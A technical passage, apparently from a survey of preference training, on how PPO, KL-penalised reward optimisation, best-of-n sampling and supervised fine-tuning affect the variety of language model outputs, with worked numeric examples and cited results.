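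When a program can check the answers, pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model with a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt scores 30% with one attempt and 99.7% with 16. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), training on checkable rewards often improves the score for a single attempt but lowers it for many attempts.

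### The 2023 comparison

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT, best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, and PPO with β = 0.05. For summarisation, they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the Reddit posts and comparisons from Stiennon's project. For instruction following, they used models that Dubois's team had already trained for AlpacaFarm. GPT-4 judged the responses against reference answers.

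Best-of-16 did best at summarising and SFT did worst, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were unfamiliar to the models. All three methods did worse on news by about the same amount. PPO did best at following instructions. Its advantage was clearest on unfamiliar requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War and then explaining its outcome and significance.

The news result depends on the judge. In a check with 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summaries to the references 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. Human labelers preferred each model's summaries 30% of the time. PPO also benefited from human comparisons that SFT did not use.

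To measure variety, Kirk's team sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The PPO model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning, though the two models did not differ meaningfully on the measure based on contradictions. Across different posts, PPO reduced variety only slightly. Best-of-16, which also uses a reward model, had about as much variety across posts as SFT, or more, so using a reward model does not by itself explain PPO's reduction.

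The researchers then trained PPO models at values of β from 0.01 to 1. As β increased, the summaries of each prompt became less varied and generally got worse, even though a larger β should bring the policy closer to the SFT model and restore its variety.

Kirk's team found no meaningful differences in variety on instruction following, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) used similar measures on instruction-following models trained with PPO, DPO and two related methods. Averaged over three measures, variety was similar for all the methods, but preference training generally made responses more alike in meaning than SFT did, as measured by Sentence-BERT.

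### Counting only the good responses

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured variety only among responses that met a standard of quality, because random words are extremely varied but useless. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned an output on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed.

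This can reverse a result. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, with 9 different behaviours, and a preference-trained model writes 24, with 15 different behaviours. The share of valid programs that are distinct falls from 90% to 63%, but the user gets 15 distinct valid programs instead of 9.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Preference-trained models repeated themselves more among their valid programs, but they wrote enough extra valid programs to produce more useful variety overall. An automatic judge rated stories from models trained with reinforcement learning as more alike than stories from SFT models, but the reinforcement learning models scored higher when the researchers weighted variety by quality.

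The comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning used only three reinforcement learning models, all from the Tülu 3 family. The best measure of variety also depends on how the model is used. If the number of samples is fixed, the count of distinct good responses matters most. How often the good ones repeat matters more to someone who can easily discard bad responses and keep sampling.

### How narrow is the tilted target?

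The penalised optimum gives some probability to every response the reference can produce, but that probability can be negligible. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Nonzero probability is therefore not enough to prevent collapse, although *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that it is.

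Suppose a prompt has two good responses, X and Y. The reference model gives X 45% of the time, Y 5% of the time and a bad response the other 50% of the time. If good responses earn a reward of 1 and bad ones earn 0, the target at β = 1 is 66% X, 7% Y and 27% bad responses. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 changes the target to 90% X, 10% Y and almost no bad responses. The odds of X to Y stay at 9 to 1 at every β because X and Y earn the same reward.

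When the scores differ, as they usually do with a learned reward, Y's share of the good responses is very sensitive to β:

| β | Equal scores | Y scores 0.1 higher | Y scores 0.1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 23% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 99.96% | 0.0005% |

When two responses' scores differ by 0.1, people prefer the higher-scoring one only 52.5% of the time, but at β = 0.01 the target almost always gives that response.

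GX-Chen and colleagues call a target varied only if every high-reward response has a high probability. By that standard, the target with equal scores is also too narrow, since Y stays rare. But it keeps all of the reference's variety among good responses, which is lost only when the scores are unequal and β is small. Plain SFT has no β and avoids this loss because it copies the proportions in its labels.

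Their remedy raises the reward of each good response that is rare under the reference. The new reward is that of a common good response, plus β times the log of how many times rarer the response is. At β = 0.1, Y's reward becomes 1 + 0.1 × log 9 = 1.22, and the target gives X and Y equal probability.

The test used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a learned reward for chat. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training and 3.96 after ordinary GRPO. With the adjusted rewards, it was 4.14 under a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 under a forward KL penalty. The standard errors are about 0.25, so only the forward KL result suggests a real gain. Variety in meaning, measured from text similarity, fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 with or without the adjustment.

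### Do people prefer typical text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to the human labels. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If labelers do this, a reward model may learn a score of the form

r(y) = true quality + α log π_ref(y)

where α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Substituting this into the tilted target gives

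π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the odds of X to Y rise from 9:1 to 81:1. A smaller β increases the exponent, so a weaker penalty amplifies the bias more.

To look for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated equally correct. People tended to rate the response that was more probable under a base model as more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence of an association, but equally correct responses can differ in quality, and clearer writing may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates also use log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so they don't show how much narrowing to expect.

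SFT on chosen responses amplifies labelers' bias towards familiar responses much less than a weakly penalised reward does, as with other biases that labelers share. Suppose the reference gives X 90% of the time and Y 10%, and labelers prefer X 60% of the time only because it is more familiar. SFT on the winners of pairs would reduce Y's share to 8.2%, while the tilted target would reduce it to 6.9% at β = 1 and 0.2% at β = 0.1. SFT on demonstrations avoids the bias in judging, although the writers may have their own habits.

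*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no training, which is to ask the model for several responses with their probabilities. People rated the variety of the results from 1 to 4:

| Request | Jokes | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 1.83 | 1.90 |
| A list | 2.93 | 2.07 |
| A list with probabilities | 3.01 | 2.39 |

For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly found that this method did no better than asking for all the answers. So tuned models can still produce varied responses that they rarely give when asked for just one.

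### Runs that miss their target

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with both answers earning the same reward of 1. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one of the numbers. In most of those runs it was 1, which the starting model was more likely to produce, and in the others it was 2.

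The shape of the target cannot explain this. The two answers have equal rewards, so runs that settle on different numbers cannot all have reached their targets. More likely, training reinforces whichever answer the policy happens to sample more often, and the penalty is too weak to correct the drift. If the reference gave each number half the time, a policy that always gave one would have a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from it, a penalty of only 0.007 points of reward at β = 0.01.

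Kirk's result with larger β also looks like a failure of optimisation, since the target approaches the SFT model as β grows. Short training cannot fully explain it, because the policy started as the SFT model and would have kept its variety by staying there. One possible cause is noise in the sampled log ratios, which affects the updates more when β is large. Kirk and colleagues did not identify the cause, but their result shows that increasing β does not reliably restore variety in practice.

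SFT can also miss its target by memorising the only labelled response to a prompt when many others would be equally good. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based stages have different effects on the spread of next-token predictions and on the variety of complete outputs. Comparing the methods on only one of these measures could therefore be misleading.

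### Can another divergence preserve more variety?

Changing the divergence does not make a rare response more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. With the combined KL and chi-squared penalty described earlier, the factor by which a response's probability changes depends only on its reward, so two responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the same is true of a forward KL penalty.

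Another divergence can limit the effect of unequal rewards, at a cost. In the example where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the targets are:

| Penalty | β | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 0.1 | 0.1% | 48% | 52% | 2.04 |
| KL | 0.75 | 13% | 29% | 58% | 2.04 |

At β = 0.1, the combined penalty keeps B common but lowers the expected reward by almost a third. A stronger KL penalty gives the same expected reward and keeps all three responses, including the worst. The combined penalty can still be useful if developers want to keep fairly good responses and remove bad ones.

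*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* blames the KL penalty for giving too much weight to majority opinions. Its method assigns separate weights to the two parts of the penalty, the entropy of the policy and the reference's log-probability. If these weights are a and b, the target becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(b/a) × e^(r(y)/a)

The ordinary penalty has a = b. Setting a to twice b takes the square root of the reference's odds, so odds of 9 to 1 for X over Y become 3 to 1. This counteracts a preference for typical text, and setting a = b + α would cancel it exactly. The paper reports more varied wording and meaning, and higher accuracy on difficult problems when the model gets many attempts.

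However, a larger a also makes the target less responsive to reward. Flattening the reference's odds makes rare nonsense more likely, as well as rare good answers, unless the reward model scores the nonsense lower. In the extreme case, when Ziegler's team kept only the entropy bonus, the policy wrote gibberish.
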